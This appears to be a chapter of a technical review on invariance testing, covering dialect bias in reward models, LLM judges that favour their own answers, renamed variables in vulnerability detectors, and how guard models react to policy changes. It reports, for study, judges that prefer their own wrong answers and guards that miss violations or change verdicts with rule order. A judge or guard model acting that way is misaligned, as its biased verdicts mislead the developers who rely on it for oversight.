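A reward model with the same weakness can pass it on to every model trained with its scores. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples from the benchmark RewardBench. Each example has a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer, and the reward model is right if it scores the better answer higher. The researchers used published grammar and spelling rules to translate all three texts into African American Language, their term for the dialect.

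All 17 models were less accurate on the translated examples, by an average of 4 percentage points (range 1 to 7). The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model ranked the refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN, but reversed that ranking when the example was translated.

A fixed penalty for the dialect couldn't have caused this drop, because both answers were in the dialect and would lose the same amount. Either the dialect interfered with how the models judged content, or the translation changed some answers more than others. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because, in earlier tests, linguistics students who spoke the dialect rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A control with random misspellings at the same rate would show how much of the drop comes from unusual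 spelling in general.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same text in mainstream English and African American Language. On the machine translations, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations of the paired differences. On 2,365 pairs written or translated by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no significant difference. These pairs were mostly social media posts without a prompt, an unusual input for a reward model, so they don't refute the first result, but they leave open whether the models penalise the dialect as people write it or mainly the output of the translation rules.

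The models also favoured answers in mainstream English when the prompts were in African American Language. This is less clearly a mistake. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less desirable when it used the dialect than when it used standard English. A developer would need to ask users before deciding that the dialect of an answer should never affect its score.

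### Judges and their own answers

An LLM judge that compares its own answer with another model's should ignore which one it wrote. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions about long texts and give a reason. A judge then had to pick the better of two such answers, shown without their authors' names. Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. They call a vote for the judge's own answer in such a case harmful self-preference.

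In these cases, judges were more likely to choose an answer that they separately identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63. Mahbub and Feng therefore tried to disguise the judge's answer. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replaced two of its words with synonyms. Harmful self-preference fell in all five of their main judges, and they give exact figures for four others:

| Judge | Chose own wrong answer, before | After two synonyms | Recognised own answers, before | After two synonyms |
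|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The swaps lowered harmful self-preference by 3 to 7 points, so most of it remained. They could have worked by making the answer worse, so Mahbub and Feng showed the same edited pairs to judges that had written neither answer. Those judges changed their preferences much less. Human annotators saw no difference in quality in 2,500 comparisons.

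These checks show that the swaps affect a judge more when the text is its own, but they don't show that recognition is the reason. Mistral-Small hardly ever recognised its own answers, yet its self-preference fell the most. In a second experiment, another model restyled code without changing what it did. Llama-3.3-70B, judging its own wrong solutions against correct ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo, chose correctly in 22.7% of cases before the restyling and 54.5% afterwards. Its ability to recognise its own code didn't fall (13.6% before, 14.3% after). The samples appear to be small, but familiarity could explain both results. A language model may favour wording it finds probable without identifying it as its own, and editing by another model makes the wording less probable.

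The swaps can also lower a judge's preference for its own correct answers. Across all cases with exactly one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges with the clearest harmful self-preference.

Mahbub and Feng then tried a more thorough disguise, in which each judge paraphrased its competitor's answer so that both answers would have the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but self-recognition and harmful self-preference both rose. They argue that without differences in style, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with. If so, style was one cue that led the judge to vote for its own answer, and agreement can lead to the same vote. A developer should not simply hide agreement as if it were a proxy, because a judge is supposed to choose the answer it assesses as correct, and in these cases its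 assessment is wrong.

This explanation doesn't account for the whole result. If style and agreement each added to the preference, making the styles equal should have reduced it, even if agreement remained. In another experiment, Mahbub and Feng combined each model's chosen option with the other model's reasoning. The three stronger judges moved towards the option they had originally rejected when it came with their own reasoning, so style did matter to them. A judge may weaken an argument it disagrees with when paraphrasing it. Humans checked the synonym swaps but not these paraphrases. Having a third model paraphrase both answers would avoid the problem.

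The size of the original bias is also uncertain. A judge that can't answer a hard question may vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it, and a simple count of the judge's votes for its own wrong answers includes these mistakes. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares such votes with a control group across 37,448 evaluation pairs and finds that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the control. Hiding the author cannot fix the rest, which doesn't depend on authorship.

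### Labels that judges can see

A visible label should be easier to hide than a style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed a test that removed almost all differences in style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Every element had fixed wording, so a judge could not recognise a model by its phrasing.

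Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Most of this difference came from the quality of the selections and from two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. After Chae and colleagues controlled for quality and severity and excluded those two judges, the average advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

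They then added a label that attributed a selection either to the judge or to another language model. Half of the labels were false. Selections with the "own" label scored about 4.9 on average, and those with the "other" label scored about 4.5. The true author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Without the label, the judges showed no average self-preference, so hiding it removes the whole effect here.

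Hiding names helps much less with ordinary text. In a test on medical answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own answers higher than a panel of outside judges did, even when they couldn't see who had written them. Showing who wrote each answer reduced this self-preference by about 8%. The judges may have responded to a shared style or to the kinds of evidence they prefer, both of which remain in an answer when the author's name is hidden.

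Other labels give a decision instead of naming an author. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, studied systems that decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing, such as a film and a film series with the same name. An LLM judge saw the two entries and the system's decision ("match" or "non-match"), then rated from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supported that decision. Reversing only the decision moved the score by more than 2 points in 53 to 99% of pairs, depending on the judge, the data and the prompt.

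These high rates don't necessarily show a failure of invariance, because a good judge should react to the reversal. If "match" is correct, "non-match" is wrong and deserves a lower score. Ravideshik and Kejriwal also make this point and treat the rates as a measure of how much the score depends on the label, not of bias. To look for bias, they counted how often the score moved towards whichever decision the judge saw. If a judge follows the evidence, its score should move this way in at most about half of the pairs. The observed share ranged from 17 to 80%, and it was clearly above that limit for all three judges in only one setting, where the two databases used nearly identical names.

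Another of their comparisons supports hiding the decision. When the judges could see the decision, their AUC for separating correct decisions from incorrect ones ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. When the models saw only the entries and predicted whether they matched, AUC reached 0.98 to 1.00 for one of the alignment systems on data with distinctive names. Developers who only need to know whether two entries match should probably hide the decision. But with the second prompt, the models also made a decision instead of checking one, which sounds easier, so the improvement may not come only from hiding the decision.

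### Recoverable but unused

Elazar and Goldberg conclude from their probes that text classifiers "likely condition on" demographic attributes, but the probes show only that h(x) contains this information. Suppose h(x) consists of two numbers, one for a tweet's sentiment and one for its dialect, and c uses only the first. A probe can recover the dialect perfectly, yet changing the dialect number never changes c's output. However, c can't use information that h(x) doesn't contain.

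A probe can also limit how large the effect might be. Suppose that a classifier flags a share p of the tweets in one dialect and a smaller share q in the other, with equally many tweets in each. Anyone could use its verdicts to guess the dialect, by guessing the first whenever it flags a tweet. This guess is right with probability

½p + ½(1 − q) = ½ + (p − q)/2.

If no probe can exceed an accuracy of a, the difference p − q is at most 2a − 1. Elazar and Goldberg measured 59.7% accuracy on new tweets, which would put the true difference between zero and about 19 percentage points. A more accurate probe would raise the upper limit.

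In the study by Chae and colleagues, a simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, about five times the rate of guessing. The selections therefore contained information about their source, but judges without labels showed almost no preference for their own selections on average. Individual judges varied a good deal, so some may have used the information to favor their own selections and others to favor those of other models.

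Some developers deliberately leave a cue in the representation and train the classifier not to respond to it, which they call functional invariance. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, do this for images. Their encoder describes an image with a list of numbers z, and they calculate how strongly each number z_j correlates with the label, ignoring the sign. They call this correlation v_j and add random noise in proportion to it:

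z̄_j = z_j + α v_j e_j,

where e_j is a random draw from a normal distribution and α sets the amount of noise. The classifier f has to predict the label from the noisy version z̄ and also pays a consistency loss, λ‖f(z) − f(z̄)‖². For small α, this penalises the classifier's sensitivity to each number in proportion to v_j². A probe could still find the cue in z, but the classifier would hardly respond to it. Judged by a probe alone, successful training would look like a failure.

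The method assumes that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than the features that should decide it. This assumption may fail in toxicity detection, where a direct threat should predict the label better than a dialect does. The noise would then make the classifier less sensitive to threats.

An unused cue is still a risk if someone later trains a new classifier on the same representation. Pal and colleagues saw this in an earlier method meant to separate shortcuts from the rest of an image's representation. The method worked with a classifier that compares distances between images, but most of its robustness disappeared with logistic regression or a small neural network. It had only scaled the shortcut down, and the new classifiers could scale it up again.

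To find out whether a classifier uses the writer's dialect, a tester has to change the dialect and see whether the verdict changes. One way is to replace the part of h(x) from which a probe predicts the dialect with the corresponding part from a similar text in the other dialect, leave the rest alone and run c again. If a newly trained probe doesn't then predict the other dialect, the edit has missed some of the information. If the dialect edit flips more verdicts than random edits of the same size, the classifier uses the dialect or something inseparable from it in h(x).

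If the tester can't access a judge's internals, the tester has to edit the text. Speakers of both dialects would write each comment in both versions and confirm that the correct verdict is the same. The tester would then compare how often the judge's verdict changes between versions with how often it changes after rewrites of similar size within one dialect. For self-preference, Mahbub and Feng's comparison with outside judges already provides much of this control, because the edited text stays the same and the only change is whether the judge wrote the original.

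## Renamed variables in software vulnerability detectors

A tester who changes the dialect of a comment needs speakers of both dialects to confirm that the correct verdict is still the same. Renamed code needs almost no such review, because a program behaves the same if a programmer changes "length" to "q7" wherever the name refers to that variable. The new name must not clash with one already in use, and calls to a renamed function from other files must change too. A tool can check both conditions, so nobody has to judge which renamed versions belong in Φ. A program that assigns rewards during training can rely on the same guarantee.

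A vulnerability detector is a classifier that reads source code, usually one function at a time, and predicts whether it contains a security flaw. A typical flaw is writing data past the end of the memory reserved for it, which can let an attacker take control of the program. Whether a function does this depends on its instructions, not on its variable names. The patches that developers publish to repair flaws also provide natural examples of edits that should change the prediction, and a patched function may differ from the vulnerable one in only a line or two.

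In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) built one test from edits that preserve the code's true label and another from edits that invert it. They write g(c) for the true label of code c, which is 1 if the code is vulnerable and 0 otherwise. An edit t preserves the label if g(t(c)) = g(c) and inverts it if g(t(c)) ≠ g(c). A good detector keeps its prediction when an edit preserves the label and changes it when an edit inverts the label.

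### Training against the worst edit

Earlier work had shown that training can make models of code much less sensitive to harmless edits. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020), Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues studied networks that predict a function's name from its body. One existing network, code2seq, correctly named a function "indexOfTarget" but changed its prediction to "search" when the researchers added two print statements to the function.

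Instead of plain augmentation, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the network always learns from the version that it handles worst. Let w be the network's weights, L its error on a program x with the correct answer y, and Q the set of permitted edits. Training then looks for the weights that minimise the average, over all training programs, of

max L(w, q(x), y), where the maximum is over every q in Q.

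For images, gradients can guide the search for the worst version, because pixel values change smoothly. Names in a program don't, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues generated all the edited versions before training. Three of their seven edits rename local variables, parameters or fields. The other four rewrite the constants "true" and "false", insert print statements, shuffle the order of local variables, or shuffle the order of parameters. An eighth version combined the three renamings with the rewritten constants and the print statements.

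On one set of Java functions, a normally trained network had an F1 score of 40.8 out of 100 on unedited code, which fell to 14.6 when the attacker could choose the worst of the eight versions. Adversarial training lowered the score on unedited code to 37.6 but raised the score under attack to 34.8.

A network trained only on the seven single edits did almost as well against the full attack, at 33.8. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that training against a weak attacker also protects against a stronger one. But the stronger attacker only combined edits the network had already seen individually. The experiment didn't test an unfamiliar type of edit, so it has no equivalent of the held-out identity words in the toxicity experiments.

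### Invariance by construction

A network can also be built so that it cannot respond to names. Ankner, Renda and Carbin (2023), in *Renamer*, found that an ordinary transformer, the standard architecture for language models, does not become invariant to renaming even when it trains on a task where names make no difference. They built a transformer that is invariant by design, and its error on a processor simulation task was between 24.79% and 52.8% lower than the ordinary one's. Ignoring names seems to have made the network more accurate here, probably because it didn't have to learn from examples that names are interchangeable.

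A later design for logical formulas, *Names Don't Matter* from 2026, illustrates how such a guarantee can work. The network makes a separate view of the input for each variable name and combines the views with an operation that is blind to which name is which. The simplest such operation is a sum. Let x_v be the view in which the variable v appears as "this variable" and all others appear as "another variable". If r is a network that processes one view, then

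F(x) = h(Σ_v r(x_v))

is invariant for any r and h, because renaming leaves every view as it was and can only change the order in which the sum adds them up.

A vulnerability detector with this architecture would have a renaming gap of exactly zero, but its output could still depend on comments, function length or parameter order.

### Training on one edit and testing on another

Risse and Böhme tested whether training a detector on one harmless edit protects it against others. They took five of the leading open-source detectors from CodeXGLUE, a widely used benchmark for models of code, and added a closely related sixth. All six were pre-trained language models for code, which they trained further to detect vulnerabilities.

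Risse and Böhme used two data sets. The first, from CodeXGLUE, has about 26,400 functions from the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU, 45.6% of them labelled vulnerable. The second, VulDeePecker, draws on two public databases of software flaws. Some of its vulnerable functions had the word "bad" in a comment above them, which would have let a detector succeed without analysing the code. Risse and Böhme searched the data by hand and replaced the cues they found.

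One of the eleven edits renames a function's parameters, and another renames the function itself. Others reorder the parameters, delete comments, or insert white space, a comment or code that never runs. One pastes code from the training set into a comment. Two larger edits move the function's body into a separate function or add a call to a new one. The eleventh applies one of the other ten, chosen at random, to each function.

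Their Algorithm 1 starts with a detector trained on unedited code. They apply one edit to every test function and measure how much the score changes. Next, they apply the same edit to every training function, train a new detector and test it on the edited test set. Finally, they test that detector on test sets changed by each of the ten other edits. With eleven edits, this gives 110 combinations for each detector and data set. The table shows the average change in score relative to a detector trained and tested on unedited code.

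| Training code | Test code | Accuracy, CodeXGLUE | F1, VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Edited | −0.025 | −0.043 |
| Edited | Same edit | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Edited | Different edit | −0.032 | −0.059 |

Training detectors on code with the same edit used in testing restored 69.0% of the lost score on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different edit increased the loss by 30.2% and 77.5%, respectively, compared with training only on unedited code.

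The 77.5% overstates the damage. It averages the six detectors' percentages, so a detector that initially lost very little can dominate it. On VulDeePecker, CoTexT's loss more than tripled, but only from 0.006 to 0.020. For GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa, training on a different edit made the loss slightly smaller.

The training design may also explain some of the extra loss. Augmentation usually adds edited copies to the original examples, but Risse and Böhme edited every training function and kept no originals. A detector might therefore train only on functions with an inserted comment, then be tested on functions with reordered parameters and no such comment. Its score on unedited code would show how much of the loss comes from the missing comment.

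When Risse and Böhme gave each training function a random edit but left out the edit used in the test, the detectors recovered part of the lost accuracy. They did better than detectors trained on one different edit, but worse than those trained on the tested edit itself. This result may overstate how well the training generalises, because several of the edits are similar. For example, training on inserted comments exposes a detector to something close to code pasted into a comment.

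### Renaming alone did little damage

These averages combine edits with very different effects. On CodeXGLUE, renaming the parameters or the function lowered the detectors' accuracy by about 1% or less, even when their training data contained no edited code. Deleting comments had a similarly small effect. Reordering the parameters lowered accuracy by 2.3% to 10.6%, depending on the detector, and adding a call to a new function lowered it by 1.8% to 18.1%.

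By this measure, the detectors came close to passing a renaming test. But accuracy can understate how many verdicts renaming changes. Risse and Böhme interpret a 1% loss to mean that 1% of verdicts changed from correct to incorrect. The loss is a net figure, because some verdicts will also have changed from incorrect to correct. If 6% of verdicts become incorrect and 5% become correct, accuracy falls by 1% although 11% of verdicts have changed. These detectors are wrong about a third of the time, so renaming could correct many verdicts by chance. The share of functions whose verdict changes would be a better measure of invariance.

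Their renamings were also narrow. One replaced parameter names with a random token and the other renamed the function, but neither renamed the local variables.

### Vulnerable functions and their patches

Algorithm 2 tests the detectors on edits that should change the verdict. Risse and Böhme looked up the patch for each vulnerable function in CodeXGLUE and extracted the repaired version. The resulting data set, VulnPatchPairs, pairs about 13,100 vulnerable functions with their patched versions. They kept CodeXGLUE's split between training and test data, so a vulnerable function in the CodeXGLUE test set is also in the VulnPatchPairs test set. They trained each detector separately on CodeXGLUE and on VulnPatchPairs, and measured its accuracy on both test sets.

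| Detector | Trained on standard data, tested on standard data | Trained on standard data, tested on pairs | Trained on pairs, tested on pairs | Trained on pairs, tested on standard data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.651 | 0.294 | 0.571 | 0.548 |
| CoTexT | 0.673 | 0.503 | 0.607 | 0.575 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.655 | 0.342 | 0.596 | 0.546 |
| PLBart | 0.633 | 0.524 | 0.598 | 0.572 |
| UniXcoder | 0.693 | 0.414 | 0.616 | 0.546 |
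| VulBERTa | 0.639 | 0.527 | 0.602 | 0.564 |
| Average | 0.657 | 0.434 | 0.598 | 0.559 |

Detectors trained in the usual way had an average accuracy of 0.657 on the standard test but 0.434 on the pairs, where random guessing would score 0.5. UniXcoder, which had the highest standard score, also scored below 0.5 on the pairs. Yet renaming had hardly affected any of the detectors. If their predictions had depended on the flaw itself, they should have handled both the patches and the new names.

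The average below 0.5 is odd. A detector that always gives a function and its patched version the same verdict gets exactly one of the two right, so its accuracy is 0.5. To do worse, it has to tell some of the versions apart and get both wrong, calling the vulnerable function safe and the patched one vulnerable. If a detector gets both verdicts right in a share a of the pairs and both wrong in a share b, its accuracy is

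½ + (a − b)/2.

An average of 0.434 therefore means b exceeds a by about 13 percentage points. Over-invariance alone can't produce this result, so some detectors must have reacted to the patches in the wrong direction.

Risse and Böhme don't explain why. Perhaps detectors learn to treat a check as a sign of danger, and patches often add one, for example that an index is not too large. Functions with many checks may be labelled vulnerable more often if they tend to handle data from outside the program. To test this, someone could add a check that is always true and see whether the detector becomes more likely to flag the function. The exact accuracies also deserve some caution. On a balanced set, accuracy must equal the average of the share of vulnerable functions a detector catches and the share of patched functions it passes, but the error rates published with these accuracies don't fit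 that rule. The two sets of figures may come from different stages of training, and the error rates can't show how the mistakes divide between missed flaws and false alarms.

Training on the pairs raised the detectors' average accuracy on pairs to 0.598. This is better than guessing, so they could pick up some of the difference between a flaw and its repair. But they might also have learned what patches typically look like, which would help on the pairs without helping them identify vulnerabilities in unfamiliar functions. Their accuracy on the standard test was only 0.559. If 45.6% of the test functions are vulnerable, as in the whole data set, calling every function safe would score about 0.544.

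### Wrong labels and missing context

One objection is that the labels are unreliable. Risse and Böhme checked 100 randomly chosen functions that CodeXGLUE labels vulnerable. They confirmed a vulnerability in 68, found none in 23, and could not decide on the other nine within ten minutes each. They argue that correct labels might change the absolute scores but should not change the comparisons much.

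A rough calculation supports them on the pairs. Suppose that a perfect detector judges a pair in which the original function was never vulnerable. It calls both versions safe and gets one right according to the labels. If the 68 confirmed functions are the only real vulnerabilities, and all the patches work, this detector would score

0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.84.

If the nine undecided functions are also vulnerable, it would score about 0.89. Wrong labels can lower a good detector's score, but they can't bring it near 0.434. They are probably part of the reason the score was only 0.598 after training on pairs, because the detectors learned from the same faulty labels.

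The detectors may also have lacked the information they needed. For example, a function that copies text into a block of memory without checking the length is safe if every function that calls it has already checked, and vulnerable if one has not. A patch might add the missing check to the copying function or to one of its callers. A detector that sees only the copying function can't tell whether the code is safe, and a person in the same position would sometimes have to guess too.

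Missing context may explain why a detector scores around 0.5 on the pairs, but it also makes the result on the standard test harder to trust. If the function alone often isn't enough to determine whether it is vulnerable, a detector that beats guessing must get some of its accuracy from features that only correlate with vulnerability. These could include the function's complexity or the part of the project it comes from. A function and its patched version share most of these features, so they help on the standard test but not on the pairs. Repeating the test on pairs with the function's callers included would show how much of the failure is due to missing context.

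All six detectors are small by current standards. CodeBERT has 125 million parameters and CoTexT has 222 million, so their scores are a poor guide to what today's large language models can do. The same test is easy to run on a large language model by giving it the two versions of a function in separate prompts.

### Names can be useful evidence

The names in a program don't affect what it does, so an ideal detector wouldn't need them. But real detectors can't always work out what a program does, and a name may help when they can't. For example, if a variable called "buffer_size" holds the number of items instead of the number of bytes, the mismatch is a good reason to look for a bug.

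Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *CARBON*, give an example of a misleading variable name. A network correctly predicted that a function should be called "sort". When they renamed its main variable from "arr" to "f", the prediction changed to "open", apparently because many file-opening functions in the training data use "f" for the file. But they cite earlier studies in which replacing all names with a placeholder made networks clearly worse at tasks such as naming functions. They therefore wanted to keep names in the input but stop them from deciding the answer on their own.

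Their method scores each program three times with the same network. One score, Z_f, comes from the code without its names, another, Z_t, from the names alone, and the third, Z_k, from the complete code. The network learns to predict the answer from all three. When it later judges a new program, it uses

Z = Z_f + Z_k + (1 − α)Z_t,

where α sets how much of the names-only score to remove. With α at 1, a name can influence the answer only through the complete code.

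This improved CodeBERT's accuracy at detecting software defects by 8.3% on renamed code and 0.9% on the original code. The difference suggests that renaming had hurt CodeBERT considerably before the treatment, whereas Risse and Böhme found a loss of about 1% or less. The choice of names could explain this. Gao and colleagues replaced every identifier with names from elsewhere in the data set, which bring their own associations, while a random token probably has none. A detector can therefore seem almost unaffected by one set of renamings and fail under another, even when both leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

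Names also affect much larger models. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on summarising programs and predicting their output. A summary has to explain what a program is for, and names are often the best evidence of that. On ClassEval, a benchmark with long, descriptive names, GPT-4o's score for summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 after renaming. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper, but after renaming it only described the code line by line.

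Predicting a program's output should not require names. Le and colleagues tested this on 96 solutions to programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. They replaced the names with neutral placeholders such as "var1", strings that look alike, or misleading names such as "compute_max" for a function that adds numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Lookalike strings | Misleading names |
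|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 75.5 |

Le and colleagues take the losses as a sign that the models rely on what names mean. The results only partly support this. If meaning were the main problem, misleading names should do the most damage, but all four models did worst with the lookalike strings. The models may have confused one variable with another, as a person would. With only 96 programs, some of the smaller differences could also be noise.

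Another experiment gives better evidence that names can act as a hidden cue. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model still gave the old input's output, which it might have memorised. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, five times when lookalike strings replaced them and twice when misleading names did. Familiar names seem to have helped it recall an answer.

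Memorisation could also affect results in vulnerability detection. The code and patches of FFmpeg and QEMU are public, so a large language model that recognises a function by its names may recall a flaw previously found in it. The model would then look better at finding flaws than it is. Changing all the names would make recognition harder but not prevent it entirely, because a model might also recognise the structure.

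### Measuring how much weight names receive

Developers can use attribution methods to try to check directly whether training has made a model rely less on variable names and more on code structure. These methods estimate how much each input token contributed to an output. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used integrated gradients, which gradually changes an empty input into the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way.

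After adversarial training, the average contribution of keywords such as "return" rose from 1.49 to 2.01 hundredths, while that of brackets fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The contribution of "words", a category that includes variable names and types, rose from 0.45 to 0.55, even though the training had taught the network to withstand renaming. Ramakrishnan and colleagues count words as meaningful features and regard the rise as an improvement. The network may have relied more on types and less on variable names, but the category doesn't separate the two.

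Budiman and Minku (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn Structure or Names?*, measured the effect of names separately. Their models had to recognise design patterns, which are standard ways of organising a program. Names often reveal the pattern. For example, programmers often put "Singleton" in the name of a class that follows the singleton pattern, which allows only one object of that class. Budiman and Minku trained five models on three versions of an existing data set of 1,300 examples from 214 Java projects. The first version kept names and comments, the second kept the names but not the comments, and the third removed the comments and replaced each name with a random string.

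They estimated each token's contribution φ_i with SHAP, a method that replaces different combinations of tokens and measures how the output changes. The share due to names is then

ρ = (sum of |φ_i| over name tokens) / (sum of |φ_i| over all tokens).

This share averaged between 0.86 and 0.89 for models trained on the original code, 0.78 or 0.79 without comments, and between 0.47 and 0.52 after training on random names. Budiman and Minku conclude that training on random names makes models rely more on structure but leaves some dependence on names.

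The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. A random name still shows where the same variable or class reappears, which is part of the program's structure. The replacement names also began with "CLS", "METH" or "VAR", which marked each one as a class, method or variable. A model could use both kinds of information without relying on how the rest of a name is spelled, and SHAP would still assign importance to the name tokens. The SHAP estimates are also rough because each run used only 30 combinations for inputs of up to 512 tokens, although Budiman and Minku repeated the runs with five random seeds.

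Their tests with changed names are easier to interpret. They scored each model by the geometric mean of two rates: the share of a pattern's examples that it finds and the share of other examples that it correctly rejects. Neither version of the code compared here had comments, so only the names differed. GraphCodeBERT, combined with a standard classifier, scored 0.981 when trained and tested on real names, but 0.450 when trained on real names and tested on random ones. After training on random names, it scored 0.877 on random names and 0.862 on real ones.

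The training had removed most of the dependence on names, but it lowered the score on code with real names by about 0.12. Whether that is a loss depends on what the detector is for. Budiman and Minku point out that nobody needs a detector to find a singleton that already has "Singleton" in its name, and that a class with that name may not be one. Going back to real names hurt the other models more. RoBERTa, with a different classifier, fell from 0.702 on random names to 0.620 on real ones, even though it had never had the chance to learn what the real names meant for this task. It had learned to handle random strings, so ordinary names were now unfamiliar to it.

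## Guard models trained on paraphrases

Random variable names keep a model from relying on what a name usually means. In 2023, developers at Meta applied the same idea to a guard model by renaming its categories of harm rather than words in the text it classified.

### Category numbers in Llama Guard

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The model's input is a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, followed by a conversation. If it labels the conversation unsafe, it also outputs the numbers of the violated categories. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Criminal planning is third on the list, so the correct output is "unsafe" followed by "O3".

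A guard trained on the same list every time could memorise that theft means "O3" without using the list. Inan and colleagues therefore shuffled the numbers across training examples to train invariance, so that theft was sometimes "O1". They also removed random categories that a conversation didn't violate, which should leave the verdict unchanged. To train sensitivity to the list, they removed every violated category from other examples and changed the label to "safe", so a guard that ignored the list would get those examples wrong.

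The Llama Guard paper reports no comparison with a guard trained without these steps, but one of its tests suggests that the guard does use the list of categories in its prompt. The test put a single category in the prompt and counted texts that violated only other categories as safe. The score was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every violation scores higher than every other text. Only 166 of the 6,769 unsafe prompts in the data concerned illegal weapons, so a guard that recognised unsafe prompts perfectly but ignored the category would score about 0.025 on weapons. Llama Guard scored 0.798. However, it had trained on the same six categories, so it may have learned what each name covers without needing the description.

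An unfamiliar policy is a harder test. On a set of prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy, Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.837 with Llama Guard's categories in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding descriptions and a few examples of each category raised it to 0.872. Inan and colleagues conclude that prompting is an effective way to adapt the guard, but changing the categories alone produced a gain of only 0.010. The two policies may forbid mostly the same things, or the guard's classifications may have depended little on which categories were listed.

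### Rules that the developer writes

Later guards accept any rules that a developer writes. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes one such guard, whose rules often have nothing to do with harm. For example, a chatbot may have to ask for consent before it writes to a database. A guard with fixed categories can't enforce such a rule even when the rule is in its prompt. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B on DynaGuard's benchmark, DynaBench, and it caught only 6 of 267 violations (about 2%). DynaGuard-8B caught 69%. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that guards do much worse on custom policies when their prompts leave out the policy, and that guards do 3 to 4% better when they reason before answering.

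Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested in *LPG* whether a guard's verdict depends on the particular rule that a text breaks. They deleted only that rule, so the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe. DynaGuard-8B switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general language model, switched in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first.

Li and colleagues conclude that the specialised training has eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. The experiment can't establish this, because it doesn't compare DynaGuard with the same model before that training. The 64% may also overstate Qwen3-4B's performance, because the model missed many violations even with the full list, and the figure may include texts that it had already called safe then. The comparison with the reasoning version is fairer, since its F1 with the full list (55.1) was close to DynaGuard's (56.6), and it still shows a large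 difference.

A further test shuffled the order of the rules, which should not matter. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, perhaps because it had learned to rely on relevant rules appearing in certain positions. The accuracy of GuardReasoner-3B, another guard, rose from 60.7% to 67.1%, but its verdict stayed the same for only 66% of texts. DynaGuard thus changed some verdicts because of rule order, in addition to keeping many that should have changed in other cases.

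General language models seem to do better. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, five LLM judges assessed records of agents' actions under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. Between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. When the policy was reworded in ways that three annotators agreed kept its meaning, at most 7.6% of verdicts changed beyond the usual variation between identical runs. This is a large difference, although the paper describes the two reactions as comparable in strength. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, changed 59% of its verdicts under the lenient policy and no more than usual after rewording.

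Image guards have a weakness similar to DynaGuard's. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that models that can recognise risky images do not consistently change their verdict when a different policy applies to the same image.

### Paraphrases of an answer

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) changed the wording of the text being judged and kept the policy the same. Their guards read a user's prompt and a language model's answer, then give a probability that the answer is safe. An answer that scores below 0.5 is judged unsafe. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41, although both are refusals and should pass.

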